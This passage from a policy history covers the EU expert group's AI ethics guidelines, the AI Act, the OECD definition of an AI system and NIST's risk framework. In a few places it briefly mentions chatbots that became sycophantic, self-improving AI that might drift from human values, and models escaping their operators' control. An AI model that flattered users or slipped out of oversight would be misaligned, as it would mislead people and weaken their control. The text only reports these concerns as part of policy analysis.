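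Smuha, by contrast, writes that members "often" did not divide by the kind of organisation they came from on the most controversial points. Smuha's examples are the principle of beneficence and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that could learn any intellectual task a person can. Klöver and Fanta's report supports this for AGI. Metzinger and others wanted to warn of AI that might become conscious, make its own moral judgements, or improve itself without supervision. Klöver and Fanta name two opponents, the academics Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, who threatened to leave the group if the passage stayed. The argument lasted until the final hour of the last meeting, and the group reduced these examples to a footnote recording the disagreement.

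Smuha does not give the red lines as an example, though, so both accounts can be true. Industry may have opposed the prohibitions while academics opposed the warnings about AGI. The evidence that industry removed the red lines is consistent but one-sided, because it comes from two members who lost the argument. Bergmann's role shows that company members did not all think alike.

The consensus rule probably helped those who wanted softer language. Smuha is right that it kept any one set of interests from imposing its views, but it also let a determined minority hold up a prohibition that most members might have accepted. A vote might not have saved the red lines either, since the 26 industry members made up exactly half the group and could have voted together.

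All the members, including Metzinger, signed the final text, and none used the right to dissent. The document did carry a notice, though, that members did not necessarily agree with every statement in it.

### The charge of ethics washing

Metzinger published his criticism in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* as soon as the Guidelines came out. In the extracts in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he called them a compromise he was not proud of, and "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague". He considered "trustworthy AI" a confused idea, since only people can deserve trust, and thought that a corporation with bad aims and robust technology would do harm more effectively. He also called the Guidelines the best text in the world on the subject. Haggstrom (2019), who had worked with Metzinger on passages that the group did not use, shared his disappointment.

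In his slides, Metzinger defines ethics washing as organising ethical debates to delay, avoid or replace regulation. This definition depends on motive, which outsiders can rarely prove, but the effects are easier to check. There was some delay. Klöver and Fanta report that the group stopped discussing laws in November 2018 to finish the Guidelines on time. The policy recommendations came out on 26 June 2019, about a month after the date given in the December draft.

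The Guidelines did not replace regulation, and the group had written in both versions that it did not want them to. Smuha points out that the Commission had asked for a non-binding text, so critics of its voluntary status should have complained to the Commission. In mid-2019, the Commission's incoming president, Ursula von der Leyen, promised to propose AI legislation within 100 days of taking office. The EU went on to pass a binding law, though companies may have hoped that voluntary ethics would be enough.

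### The recommendations and the self-assessment list

Pachl and Bonefeld-Dahl, who had taken opposite sides on red lines, jointly led the drafting on regulation. The resulting Policy and Investment Recommendations went further than the Guidelines. They asked the EU to consider binding rules for the group's own "critical concerns", as well as mandatory traceability, auditing and advance oversight for AI systems that could significantly affect people's lives. They also recommended banning AI-enabled mass scoring of individuals, which restored one of the red lines less than three months after the Guidelines came out.

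The group's new audience may explain this better than a change in its views. Prohibiting a use of AI in guidelines for companies would have meant asking firms to give it up voluntarily while their competitors could continue. A prohibition recommended to lawmakers would bind every firm if they adopted it and none if they did not. Access Now still thought the group had done too little, and in its *European Union more big words on AI but where are the actions*, Fanny Hidvegi asked for "clarity on safeguards, red lines, and enforcement mechanisms".

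The group had meant to test its assessment list on real cases in medical diagnosis and treatment, autonomous driving, insurance premiums, and profiling and law enforcement before publishing it, but ran out of time. It published a trial version in April 2019 and invited organisations to try it. Molavi (2019) reported that over 450 had registered. The trial ran from 26 June to 1 December 2019. The organisers also interviewed some organisations in depth, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The final Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI) followed in July 2020 as a document and a prototype web tool.

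The Commission published a White Paper on AI in February 2020. Two ethicists from the High-Level Expert Group criticised it in a Tagesspiegel Background article, *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, saying the Commission had not listened to its own experts.

### From the Guidelines to the AI Act

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024. The expert group's work influenced the Act in two ways.

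In the memorandum accompanying its AI Act proposal, the Commission wrote that it had derived the duties for high-risk systems (those used in sensitive areas such as hiring or policing) from the Guidelines, which more than 350 organisations had piloted. Data governance, transparency, human oversight and robustness all became legal duties for such systems. Societal and environmental well-being, the one requirement in the Guidelines that was missing from the December draft, has no direct counterpart among these duties and depends mostly on voluntary codes of conduct.

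All seven requirements also appear by name in recital 27. Recitals, the introductory paragraphs of an EU law, help courts interpret it but create no duties of their own. In 2023 the European Parliament voted to put general principles taken from the Guidelines into an article covering every AI system, but in the final negotiations with the member states' governments they ended up in the recital, which calls them non-binding.

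The red lines returned in Article 5 of the AI Act, which lists prohibited practices. Companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Metzinger had written in 2019 that realistically only the next Commission could draw convincing red lines. That Commission's proposal for the Act had four prohibitions: harmful subliminal manipulation, exploitation of certain people's vulnerabilities, social scoring by public authorities, and live face recognition or other remote biometric identification by police in public places.

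The legislators then lengthened the list of prohibited practices. Parliament and the governments both wanted the ban on social scoring to cover private companies too. Parliament also pushed for prohibitions on collecting face images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras, on sorting people by sensitive traits such as religion from their biometric data, on certain kinds of crime prediction, and on emotion recognition. Each entered the final Act in some form, though the ban on emotion recognition covers only workplaces and schools and has exceptions for medical and safety uses. Parliament had also voted for a complete ban on live face recognition in public, but the final Act lets police use it to look for missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent an imminent attack, and to find suspects in serious crimes.

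| "Critical concern" in the 2018 draft | Treatment in the AI Act of 2024 |
|---|---|
| Identification without consent | Ban on live police use in public places, with exceptions; ban on indiscriminate collection of face images |
| Covert AI systems | No ban; a duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious |
| Citizen scoring | Ban, for public authorities and companies, under set conditions |
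| Lethal autonomous weapons | Outside the Act, which exempts military uses |
| Longer-term concerns, including self-improving AGI | No ban; partly within the rules for the most capable general-purpose models |

The AI Act's ban on social scoring is legally binding, as Metzinger wanted, but its terms are closer to the qualified December draft than to the leaked one. It applies only if a score leads to unfavourable treatment that is disproportionate or happens in a setting unrelated to the behaviour scored.

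It is hard to measure how much of this came from the group. The link to the high-risk duties is firm, since the Commission acknowledged the Guidelines as their origin. For the prohibitions, the group was one influence among several. Parliament had its own views, organisations such as Access Now campaigned for bans throughout, and public alarm about scoring in China predated the Guidelines. But the group had written down the two central items in 2018, before any legislative proposal existed.

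### How the work has held up

ALTAI is the least tested part of the group's work. Of the about 450 organisations that registered for the trial, the Commission counted over 350 that took part, a good response for a voluntary exercise. But those volunteers were probably more interested in AI ethics than most companies. Organisations that use the finished list don't have to publish their answers or tell anyone they used it, so there is no reliable count of users and no easy way to learn whether any changed a system as a result.

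The group chose its four test cases well. Under the 2024 Act, AI used in policing, in pricing life and health insurance, and in many medical devices can count as high-risk. Separate vehicle legislation covers most questions about driverless cars.

The Guidelines did not anticipate general-purpose models, which can write, translate, program and do many other tasks. In the December draft, the group wrote that all current AI was "domain-specific" and needed engineers to specify its targets precisely. Two months later, before the final text was published, OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could attempt several language tasks without specific training for them. The group expected developers to know what a system was for and adapt the questions to that use, but the developer of a general-purpose model cannot know most of its uses in advance.

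The Commission's 2021 proposal had the same weakness, because it classified systems by their intended purpose and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. The member states' governments began drafting such rules in spring 2022, before ChatGPT appeared that November. Parliament wrote its own in 2023, when ChatGPT had made the gap obvious, and the two agreed on a final version that December. The group's broad requirements, such as transparency and data governance, apply reasonably well to these models, but its assessment list is harder to apply.

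The members who wanted to keep the longer-term concerns had come closer to identifying the problem. In a footnote to the December draft, they described an AGI that could build more powerful successors and might lose its alignment with human values in the process, even if its designers had carefully built those values in. Many of their colleagues thought this unrealistic. Legislators later included models that copy themselves or train other models among the risks listed in recital 110 of the Act, which covers the most capable general-purpose models.

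## The OECD expert group and the definition of an AI system

While the Commission's expert group argued over red lines, an OECD expert group was writing principles that many more governments could accept. The OECD, a Paris-based organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, wanted its members to agree on how to handle AI, which meant agreeing on what counted as AI. The definition they adopted in 2019 consists of one sentence and a short remark on autonomy. The EU later put a revised version into the AI Act, and in July 2026 a United Nations scientific panel published a looser definition.

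### The expert group

The OECD's digital policy committee decided in May 2018 to set up an informal group of experts, and the OECD lists 55 participants. National delegations accounted for 31 of them, mostly civil servants with a few academics, and the European Commission sent two. Business, trade unions, civil society and engineers had nine seats between them. The OECD invited the other 13, who included people from MIT, Harvard, DeepMind and OpenAI. One of them was OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark, who had co-written the Oxford report on malicious uses. Three countries outside the OECD took part (Russia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates), but China had no delegate.

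Governments had the majority in the OECD's expert group, whereas the Commission's group drew half its members from industry and none from a government. The OECD group's chair, the South Korean vice-minister Wonki Min, also chaired the committee that would receive its work. The experts were therefore unlikely to propose anything that governments could not sign.

The group first met in Paris on 24 and 25 September 2018, according to *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a note from TUAC, the trade unions' advisory committee to the OECD. It met four times, the last in February 2019 at the World Government Summit in Dubai. Marko Grobelnik, an AI researcher from Slovenia, and Javier Juárez Mojica, a commissioner at Mexico's telecommunications regulator, led a subgroup on the question "What is AI". The OECD's later post *What is AI?* explains that the organisation decided from the outset to define an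 "AI system" because that is more useful to policymakers than a definition of "AI" in the abstract. Public ideas of AI also change, and most people no longer think of software that reads printed text as AI, although it still uses textbook AI methods.

The OECD published the group's conclusions in a paper, *Scoping the OECD AI Principles*. The digital policy committee used the paper to draft a formal recommendation, which it approved in March 2019. Ministers adopted the recommendation on 22 May.

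The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) contains five principles for everyone involved in AI, on topics such as human rights, transparency and safety. It also makes five recommendations to governments, on topics such as research funding and retraining workers. It is not legally binding, but governments that sign up to it make a political commitment. AIhub (2019) listed the first signatories as the OECD's 36 members plus Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania.

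Less than three weeks later, ministers from the G20 (2019), a forum of the world's largest economies, met in Tsukuba, Japan, and attached non-binding AI principles "drawn from the OECD Recommendation" to their joint statement. This brought in China, India and other countries that had not signed the OECD text, but on weaker terms. In the annex, the G20 "supports" the five principles but only "takes note of" the recommendations to governments. The annex also leaves out the definition of an AI system, so China could back the principles without accepting the OECD's definition of the systems they covered.

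### The definition from 2019 to 2026

The 2019 definition covers any machine-based system that pursues "a given set of human-defined objectives" by producing predictions, recommendations or decisions, as long as these outputs affect a real or virtual environment. A spam filter fits the definition because a person sets the objective of catching unwanted mail, the software predicts which messages are spam, and its predictions change what reaches the inbox.

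The table compares this wording with three later versions. The last comes from the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), written by 40 experts from around the world.

| Text | Objectives | Outputs | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, May 2019 | "Human-defined" | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | Systems are "designed to operate" with varying autonomy |
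| OECD, November 2023 | "Explicit or implicit" | Content added | Systems "vary in their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness" |
| EU AI Act, Article 3(1), 2024 | "Explicit or implicit" | Same as OECD 2023 | "Designed to operate" with varying autonomy; "may exhibit adaptiveness" |
| UN panel, July 2026 | None mentioned | Actions added | "Varying degrees of autonomy and adaptiveness" |

The 2019 list of outputs did not include text, images and other content, which most people now use AI to produce. The omission is a little surprising because OpenAI announced its text generator GPT-2 in the same month as the group's last meeting, and OpenAI's policy director was a member. The OECD now says that content is technically a kind of prediction, recommendation or decision. A language model writes by predicting one word after another, so on a technical reading the 2019 definition already covered ChatGPT.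 But few people would call a poem or a fake photograph a prediction. The 2019 list was also closed, whereas the 2023 version puts "such as" before its examples.

### How the EU and the OECD influenced each other

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had a different definition. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2023), it defined AI as software that was developed with one of the techniques listed in an annex and worked towards "human-defined objectives". It included "content" among the outputs two and a half years before the OECD's definition did. The member states' governments feared that the Commission's definition would cover ordinary software and wanted to limit it to certain techniques. Parliament preferred to follow the OECD.

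In March 2023, the trade news site Biometric Update published the wording that Parliament's negotiators had drafted for the definition of an AI system. It listed the OECD's three outputs but not content. Four months after ChatGPT's release, the negotiators had dropped "content", the word that best described what ChatGPT produced, apparently to match the OECD's 2019 text. This did little damage because their list was open-ended, but it illustrates a drawback of copying expert wording.

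The negotiators' text also contained the phrase "explicit or implicit objectives", eight months before the OECD adopted it. Karathanasis (2023) points out in *Defining AI Systems* that Parliament wanted to align the Act closely with international work. Its negotiators may have known where the OECD's discussions were heading, or the OECD may have borrowed the phrase from them. The dates are consistent with either explanation, but the OECD says it hoped its revision would bring broad alignment with the EU and Japan.

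The legislative history also shows that the phrase "designed to operate" never left the EU's drafts, although in the table it disappears in 2023, returns in 2024 and disappears again in 2026. Parliament took it from the OECD's 2019 text and kept it after the OECD had dropped it. Article 3(1), which the European Commission reproduces on its website, combines the 2019 phrase with the OECD's newer wording on inference, content and adaptiveness.

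### Who revised it

The OECD had to report on the Recommendation within five years of adopting it. While preparing that report, member countries decided to change the definition first. They considered this urgent because the EU's negotiators were close to finishing the AI Act, and a change made after the Act would have left the two texts inconsistent. The digital policy committee and its working party on AI governance approved the new wording at a joint session on 16 October 2023, and the OECD's governing Council adopted it on 8 November.

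Sources differ on who wrote the new definition. Karathanasis names Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, as the person behind it. The Living Library, a site that collects policy research, credits Russell with the OECD post that explains the changes, while the Digital Government Hub credits the same post to Karine Perset, an OECD official. Russell was not among the 55 members of the original expert group. The OECD credits the revision to its member countries.

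This process was much more closed than the one in 2018. The OECD published the new sentence on LinkedIn after its members had approved it, and was surprised to receive a record number of comments, whereas the Commission's expert group had asked for comments on a draft it could still change. In December 2023 the committee approved a memorandum with a fuller explanation, which the OECD published in March 2024 (OECD, 2024).

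### The OECD's reasons

The most disputed change is the loss of "human-defined". The OECD's memorandum describes four kinds of objective, which can overlap:

- A developer writes the objective into the system, as with a game-playing program that has to win.
- The objective is implicit in rules. A driving system may have a rule to stop at red lights, though nobody has programmed in the underlying aim of avoiding accidents.
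- The objective is implicit in the training data. A language model learns to imitate human writing, and its engineers may not know what aims it picks up on the way.
- Nobody fully knows the objective in advance, because the system learns what its users want by interacting with them.

The phrase "human-defined" fits the first kind well and the others less well. The OECD added in the memorandum that a system's objectives, even implicit ones, "can always be traced back to a human" who began its development, but the sentence that lawmakers copied does not include this point.

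The OECD had a different reason for rewriting the statement about autonomy. Readers might have taken "operate with varying levels" to mean that a single system's autonomy rises and falls over time, when the OECD meant that some systems are more autonomous than others. This explains why the OECD removed "varying levels" but not why it removed "designed". Writing that developers design different systems with different levels of autonomy would have fixed the ambiguity while still referring to the developers' role.

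The other changes are easier to defend. The OECD changed "real" environments to "physical" ones because virtual environments are real too. It added "adaptiveness" because some systems keep changing after release, such as a speech recogniser that adjusts to its owner's voice. This matters to regulators because a safety test at release may be a poor guide to a system that has since learned from new data. The OECD notes that checking every future version is much harder than checking a fixed one.

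### Uptake

The definition has been widely adopted. The OECD (2024) reported to ministers that the EU had adopted the updated wording in the AI Act, and the Council of Europe in its treaty on AI and human rights. Members also revised the principles in May 2024, adding, among other things, that people should be able to override a harmful system or shut it down safely. According to the OECD's *Evolving with innovation*, 47 jurisdictions now endorse the principles.

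The principles' effect on national policy is harder to judge. By January 2024, 41 of the 46 countries that had signed up to them had a national AI strategy, while only a few countries worldwide had one in 2017. Many of the 41 would surely have written one anyway. Italy, Korea, Lithuania and Türkiye told the OECD that their strategies draw on the principles, which is better evidence, though the OECD was asking about the success of its own work.

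### The missing developers

Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, argues that definitions of AI since 2019 have increasingly left out the people who build it, although the AI Act again treated autonomy as a design decision. The OECD's 2019 definition refers to human developers twice, once as setting the objectives and once as designing the system. The UN panel's definition mentions neither role, and so describes what Salvaggio calls a "system from nowhere". It defines AI systems as machines that "perceive, learn and act", and adds that modern ones "learn from experience represented by data".

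Salvaggio's best example is a passage in the UN report about chatbots that "have developed sycophancy", the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Companies strengthened this tendency by training chatbots on human ratings of their answers, and executives then chose to release the products. A policymaker who reads only that chatbots developed sycophancy may not think to ask about training methods or business models. Salvaggio also objects that the panel hardly mentions the workers who label data and moderate content, and contrasts its language with that of the UN's climate panel, which states plainly that human activity causes global warming.

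The criticism is weaker when applied to the OECD and the EU. A company can dispute any condition in a legal definition. If the AI Act covered only systems with human-defined objectives, a developer could argue that nobody had defined the objective that caused the harm. Removing the condition makes that defence harder. The article that defines an AI system also defines the "provider" who develops one, and the Act places most duties for high-risk systems on providers. The OECD says it deliberately left liability out of its definition because responsibility "ultimately rests with humans" and each country should decide how to assign it.

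The UN report creates no duties, and its influence depends on how it leads readers to think, so the kind of wording Salvaggio criticises matters more there. The panel did discuss developers, though. It wrote that companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, and that these models learn from "human cultural traces" such as texts and images. Salvaggio approvingly quotes the panel's finding that the "primary drivers of harm are design and deployment decisions".

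The UN definition has another problem, which Salvaggio does not raise. By making learning the common feature of modern AI, the panel leaves little room for systems that run on rules written by people, which the OECD deliberately included. If a government borrowed the panel's wording for a law, the law might not cover a benefits office that used such a system to refuse claims. The panel did introduce its description with "broadly speaking", and it was mainly concerned with general-purpose models. It can change the wording in its next annual report, which the United Nations plans to use at a meeting in New York in May 2027. Salvaggio wants the panel to start from its own finding about design and deployment decisions.

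## The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote its guidance on AI in public and let anyone comment on the drafts, whereas the OECD revised its definition in private and published it when the work was done. NIST is part of the Commerce Department and is best known for measurement standards and cybersecurity guidance. It does not regulate companies. Congress told it in the defence authorisation act for 2021 to develop "a voluntary risk management framework for trustworthy [AI] systems", as the law firm Wiley reports in *NIST Seeks Feedback on Draft AI Risk Management Framework*.

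### Eighteen months of consultation

NIST began with a public request for information in July 2021 and held a workshop that October. In December, NIST (2021) published a concept paper and took comments on it until late January. It released the initial draft of its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022) on 17 March, shortly before another workshop, and a second draft on 18 August. After a final workshop in October, NIST released version 1.0 on 26 January 2023.

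NIST counted about 400 sets of formal comments from more than 240 organisations on the drafts, and more than 800 participants on the opening day of one workshop.

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, the agency's web page on the project, calls this process "consensus-driven", but the term means less here than it does at ISO. Nobody voted, no rule fixed how much agreement a passage needed, and commenters could not appeal. NIST's staff read the comments and decided what to change. However, NIST promised to publish every comment on the second draft, so anyone can compare a comment with the next version and look for its effects.

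Open consultation favours organisations with the resources to respond repeatedly. The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), which represents large technology companies, responded to the request for information, the concept paper and both drafts. In its last letter, ITI said it was pleased to see some of its earlier suggestions in the text.

### Four functions and seven characteristics

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) uses the usual definition of risk, which combines how likely an event is with how bad it would be. It divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage.

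Suppose an employer wants to buy software that shortlists job applicants. Under "govern", the employer decides who is responsible for the software, trains the staff who will use it and writes policies. Under "map", it works out what the software is for, whom it affects and how it might go wrong. Under "measure", it tests whether, for example, the software rejects qualified women more often than qualified men. Under "manage", it ranks the problems, decides whether to fix them, accept them or drop the software, and plans for failures. Governing applies to the whole organisation all the time, while the other functions apply to a particular system. NIST divides the four functions into 19 categories and 72 subcategories. Each subcategory describes a result to reach, and a companion *Playbook* suggests ways of reaching it.

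The measuring function needs something to measure, so NIST lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI.

| Characteristic | What it means |
|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | The system does the job it is meant for, accurately and without failing |
| Safe | It does not endanger life, health, property or the environment |
| Secure and resilient | It keeps out attackers and recovers from unexpected events |
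| Accountable and transparent | People can find out about the system and who is responsible for it |
| Explainable and interpretable | People can learn how it works and what its outputs mean |
| Privacy-enhanced | It protects anonymity, confidentiality and control over personal data |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | Its makers and users look for discrimination and reduce it |

Validity is the base for the other characteristics, since a hiring tool that cannot identify good applicants is useless however well it protects privacy. NIST warns that the characteristics can conflict. For example, protecting privacy when data are scarce may make a system less accurate, and NIST says that analysis can reveal this trade-off but cannot resolve it. The list overlaps heavily with the seven requirements of the European Commission's expert group, but it has no separate heading for human oversight or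 for societal and environmental well-being.

### What the commenters changed

NIST's March 2022 draft of the list had twelve items in three classes: technical characteristics such as accuracy, socio-technical characteristics such as privacy, and guiding principles such as fairness. A reader at Avanade, an IT consultancy, objected in margin notes that the characteristic is fairness, while reducing harmful bias is an activity. He also asked NIST to distinguish security, which prevents attacks, from resilience, which keeps a system going through them. The draft had put both under the heading "Resilience or ML Security". In August NIST replaced the three classes with a single list, which combined fairness and the management of bias in one item, and explained that security and resilience are "related but distinct".

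ITI's letter on the August draft allows a closer comparison.

| What ITI asked for | What NIST published in January 2023 |
|---|---|
| A statement that a risk nobody can measure is not therefore "high or infinite" | A statement that it is not necessarily "either a high or low risk" |
| A sentence on the lack of industry consensus about how to measure risk | A paragraph on the lack of consensus, not limited to industry |
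| A distinction between systems that affect people and systems that do not | Lower initial priority for some systems that do not deal with people, with a warning that they can still affect safety and society |
| A fifth function, "Respond", for handling incidents | Not added; incidents stayed under "manage" |
| Criteria for judging how risky a particular use is | Not added |

ITI feared that regulators or cautious managers would treat missing data as a reason to halt a project. NIST accepted the point but added the words "or low," which also stopped companies from treating missing data as a sign of safety. The sentence on consensus closely matches the wording of ITI's letter, which is its likely source, although another commenter may have made the same request.

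ITI also asked how NIST's division between designers, developers and deployers would work for general-purpose AI, whose developer has little control over how customers use it. The comment period closed two months before ChatGPT appeared. In the final text, NIST added that a company deploying someone else's pre-trained model may overlook risks specific to its use.

Another edit is relevant to the dispute over the missing developers. In March, NIST defined AI as processes that "learn from data", which left out software that runs on rules written by people. In August, it adopted the OECD's definition, including the words "human-defined objectives". By January, NIST had removed "human-defined", ten months before the OECD did the same in its own text.

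### No fixed level of acceptable risk

In both drafts and the final version, NIST declined to specify how much risk is acceptable. It defines risk tolerance as an organisation's readiness to bear risk in pursuit of its goals. Where a law or an industry rule sets a limit, the organisation should follow it. Otherwise, it should define its own "reasonable" tolerance and document what it does.

There are good reasons for NIST's decision not to publish a single figure. An error rate that hardly matters in film recommendations would be intolerable in cancer screening, so one figure would be wrong for almost every use. How much accuracy to give up for fairness is also a question of values, which a measurement agency has no special authority to answer. Courts and customers might also have treated a published figure as a legal limit, though no legislature had approved it. Researchers from UC Berkeley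 accepted the decision because organisations could still use the framework to identify the most urgent risks.

The organisation that sets the risk tolerance is often not the one that suffers the harm. For example, two employers might buy the same shortlisting software, which wrongly rejects 6 per cent of qualified men and 12 per cent of qualified women. One employer accepts a gap of at most three percentage points, so it must fix the software or drop it. The other accepts a gap of up to ten and goes ahead. Both have followed the framework and can document it, but the second may still be breaking discrimination law. The ACLU, an American civil liberties organisation, raised this kind of problem in its comments on the second draft. It wanted NIST to address the competing incentives of organisations that seek profit and a society in which some groups tolerate risk less than others.

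Industry was not entirely happy either. ITI had asked throughout for a method of judging how risky a use is, because its members would otherwise have to invent their own. But it did not want NIST to label particular uses or whole sectors high-risk, so it was not asking for a limit.

The framework comes closest to setting a limit where it describes when work on a system should stop. In August NIST wrote that development and deployment should cease where a system presents "the highest risk", for instance because severe harm is already occurring, until the organisation has "sufficiently mitigated" the risks. In January NIST changed "the highest risk" to "unacceptable negative risk levels" and "sufficiently mitigated" to "sufficiently managed". The first change is an improvement, since every organisation has a highest-risk system and most of those are harmless. The second makes the condition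 weaker, because a company can manage a risk by accepting it.

The ACLU had asked for more substantial guidance on whether to build a system at all, including a comparison with alternatives that do not use AI. The final text tells organisations to decide whether a project should proceed and to consider viable non-AI alternatives, but gives no test for when a project should be rejected.

### The Generative AI Profile

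The framework came out eight weeks after ChatGPT and contained almost nothing specific about it. NIST had planned for such gaps with "profiles", supplements that apply the framework's four functions to one technology or sector. In June 2023 it announced a public working group on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and other content. More than 2,500 people joined. Their discussions led NIST to concentrate on governance, tracing where content comes from, testing before release, and disclosing incidents.

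President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 then set a 270-day deadline for the profile. NIST (2024) invited comments on a draft until 2 June and says it published the final version on 26 July, the last day allowed. Between the draft and the final version, the agency cut the suggested actions from more than 400 to just over 200.

The profile covers twelve risks:

| Risk | Example |
|---|---|
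| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear information | Easier access to knowledge useful for weapons |
| Confabulation | False statements that the system presents with confidence |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Instructions for self-harm |
| Data privacy | A model that reveals personal details from its training data |
| Environmental impacts | Electricity use in training and running models |
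| Harmful bias or homogenization | Stereotyped outputs, or outputs that all sound alike |
| Human-AI configuration | Users who trust a chatbot too much or grow attached to it |
| Information integrity | Disinformation at scale |
| Information security | Help with hacking, or attacks on the model itself |
| Intellectual property | Copies of protected works |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Fake sexual images of real people |
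| Value chain and component integration | Faults in data or software from a supplier |

NIST chose the risks on this list by applying two conditions, rather than by a ranking or a vote as the UCL workshop did. Generative AI had to create the risk or make it worse, and the risk had to have an existing base of evidence. NIST therefore left out what it called speculative risks from more advanced future systems, such as a model that escapes its operators' control.

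The evidence condition made the list good at covering harms that had already begun. It includes fake sexual images and help with weapons, which neither English workshop had listed separately. But NIST was writing more than five years later, so the comparison is weak evidence of which method better anticipates harms. A list restricted to documented harms cannot anticipate new ones, and it needs continual updating.

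### State laws that reward companies for following it

NIST wrote in the initial draft that nobody should use the framework "in any way to certify an AI system", and in the second draft that it was "not a compliance mechanism". Two states have nonetheless given the framework a role in deciding whether a company has broken the law.

In 2024 Colorado's legislature passed an act on AI systems that help make important decisions about people, in areas such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. It required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Firms using such systems needed a risk management programme, and the law named NIST's framework and the international management standard ISO/IEC 42001 as benchmarks for judging it. A firm that found a violation through its own testing, review or user feedback and corrected it had a defence against liability if it otherwise complied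 with the latest version of NIST's framework or an equivalent.

In August 2025, Colorado's lawmakers moved the law's start date from February to June 2026. Pressure for a rewrite continued, so the 2024 wording may not reflect what the state requires now.

Texas took a lighter approach in a 2025 act that came into force on 1 January 2026. It mainly prohibits intentional misuse, such as developing AI to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage people to harm themselves. A company that discovers a violation through an internal review has a defence if it substantially complies with the latest version of the Generative AI Profile or with another recognised framework.

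These provisions resemble Europe's presumption of conformity, but compliance with the framework is much harder to check. An inspector can test a product against a standard that contains a limit. The framework contains no limits, so a company in Colorado or Texas would have to show that it had followed a process whose most important setting, the risk tolerance, it chose for itself. Leaving that choice to companies was reasonable in voluntary guidance, but it is harder to defend when following the guidance can excuse a company from a penalty.

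Both states also refer to the latest version rather than the 2023 or 2024 text. Unlike the definition that the EU copied from the OECD, these provisions can keep up with the technology, but a federal revision can also change a company's defence in Texas without a vote by the state's legislature.

### The order to revise it

The framework is now being revised. In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House told NIST to revise it "to eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change", according to NIST's website. NIST had expected to hold a formal review, with input from the AI community, by 2028. This time the White House decided part of the outcome before any consultation began.

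The instruction would affect few words in the framework itself. The clearest target is a category under "govern" that gives priority to "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility" in managing AI risk. NIST could delete it without changing the seventh characteristic, since testing a hiring tool for harmful bias does not depend on who tests it. The order names only the framework. If NIST extended the instruction to the Generative AI Profile, which the Texas act names, the profile would lose more, because misinformation is central to the risk it calls information integrity, and climate is closely related to its risk on environmental impacts.

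NIST has been slow to finish revising the framework. In March 2026 it listed the revision among its tasks under the Action Plan, alongside new work on testing models and on secure data centres (NIST, 2026). In August, more than a year after the order, its site still carried the 2023 text with a notice that a revised version was in progress.

In the meantime, NIST has done more on security and incidents. In GovCIO Media's *NIST Explains What's Next for Federal AI Standards*, NIST researcher Martin Stanley discusses new AI-specific additions to the agency's catalogue of security controls. In April 2026 NIST published a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure. In May it held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced the resulting report in November. The report proposes new resources to help model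 developers prepare for incidents, which is close to what ITI wanted from a "Respond" function four years earlier.

The "SI" in that title stands for "super intelligence". On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to use it in place of "artificial intelligence". *AI by any other name?* (Dickey) reports that the order left existing legal definitions unchanged for now. By the next day NIST had retitled its nine-year-old web page on artificial intelligence *Super intelligence* (2017), but the page still listed the framework under its old name. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found that some agencies were still writing "AI" in December. A company in Colorado or Texas that wants to rely on "the most recent version" may eventually have to show that a document with a different name is the one its state meant.

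### What companies do

Nobody has a reliable count of the organisations that use the framework. When NIST published it, the agency released statements from some that had promised to use or promote it. These are evidence of early support, but not of whether the organisations followed through. Support from large companies has lasted. In slides on NIST's AI programmes, Schlenoff quotes IBM's 2025 advice that the government should keep using the framework to align allies' AI policies with its own. Schlenoff also mentions plans for more guidance to help federal agencies apply the framework.

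Evidence about behaviour has to come from research on neighbouring questions. NIST wants organisations to draw on a broad range of people, including those a system may harm, when they look for risks. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, examined whether companies do this. They read 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, none of them companies, and found five reasons for involving outsiders:

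- to shift some decision-making power to the people affected;
- to understand the setting in which the system will operate;
- to anticipate risks;
- to build understanding and trust;
- to let the public scrutinise the system.

The researchers then surveyed 130 people who work on AI and interviewed ten of them. Companies consulted others, but mostly for commercial reasons such as pleasing customers and complying with rules. They concluded that these practices contribute little to the aims in the guidance, and that commercial incentives discourage companies from going further.

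The study did not test NIST's framework, and it used a convenience sample. The researchers recruited 99 of the 130 respondents through a paid survey platform that had no filter for AI practitioners, so they relied on screening questions and respondents' own descriptions of their work. The interviewees volunteered from the survey and were probably more interested in the subject than their colleagues. That bias should have made practice look better than it is, which strengthens the evidence for the gap.

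NIST warned in the framework that using it would not by itself create the right incentives, and that managing risk well takes commitment from senior managers. The defences in Colorado and Texas do create an incentive, but it is for testing, reviews and paperwork, and neither defence depends on whether a company consulted job applicants about the software that rejected them.

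## Delphi-based reporting standards for medical AI trials

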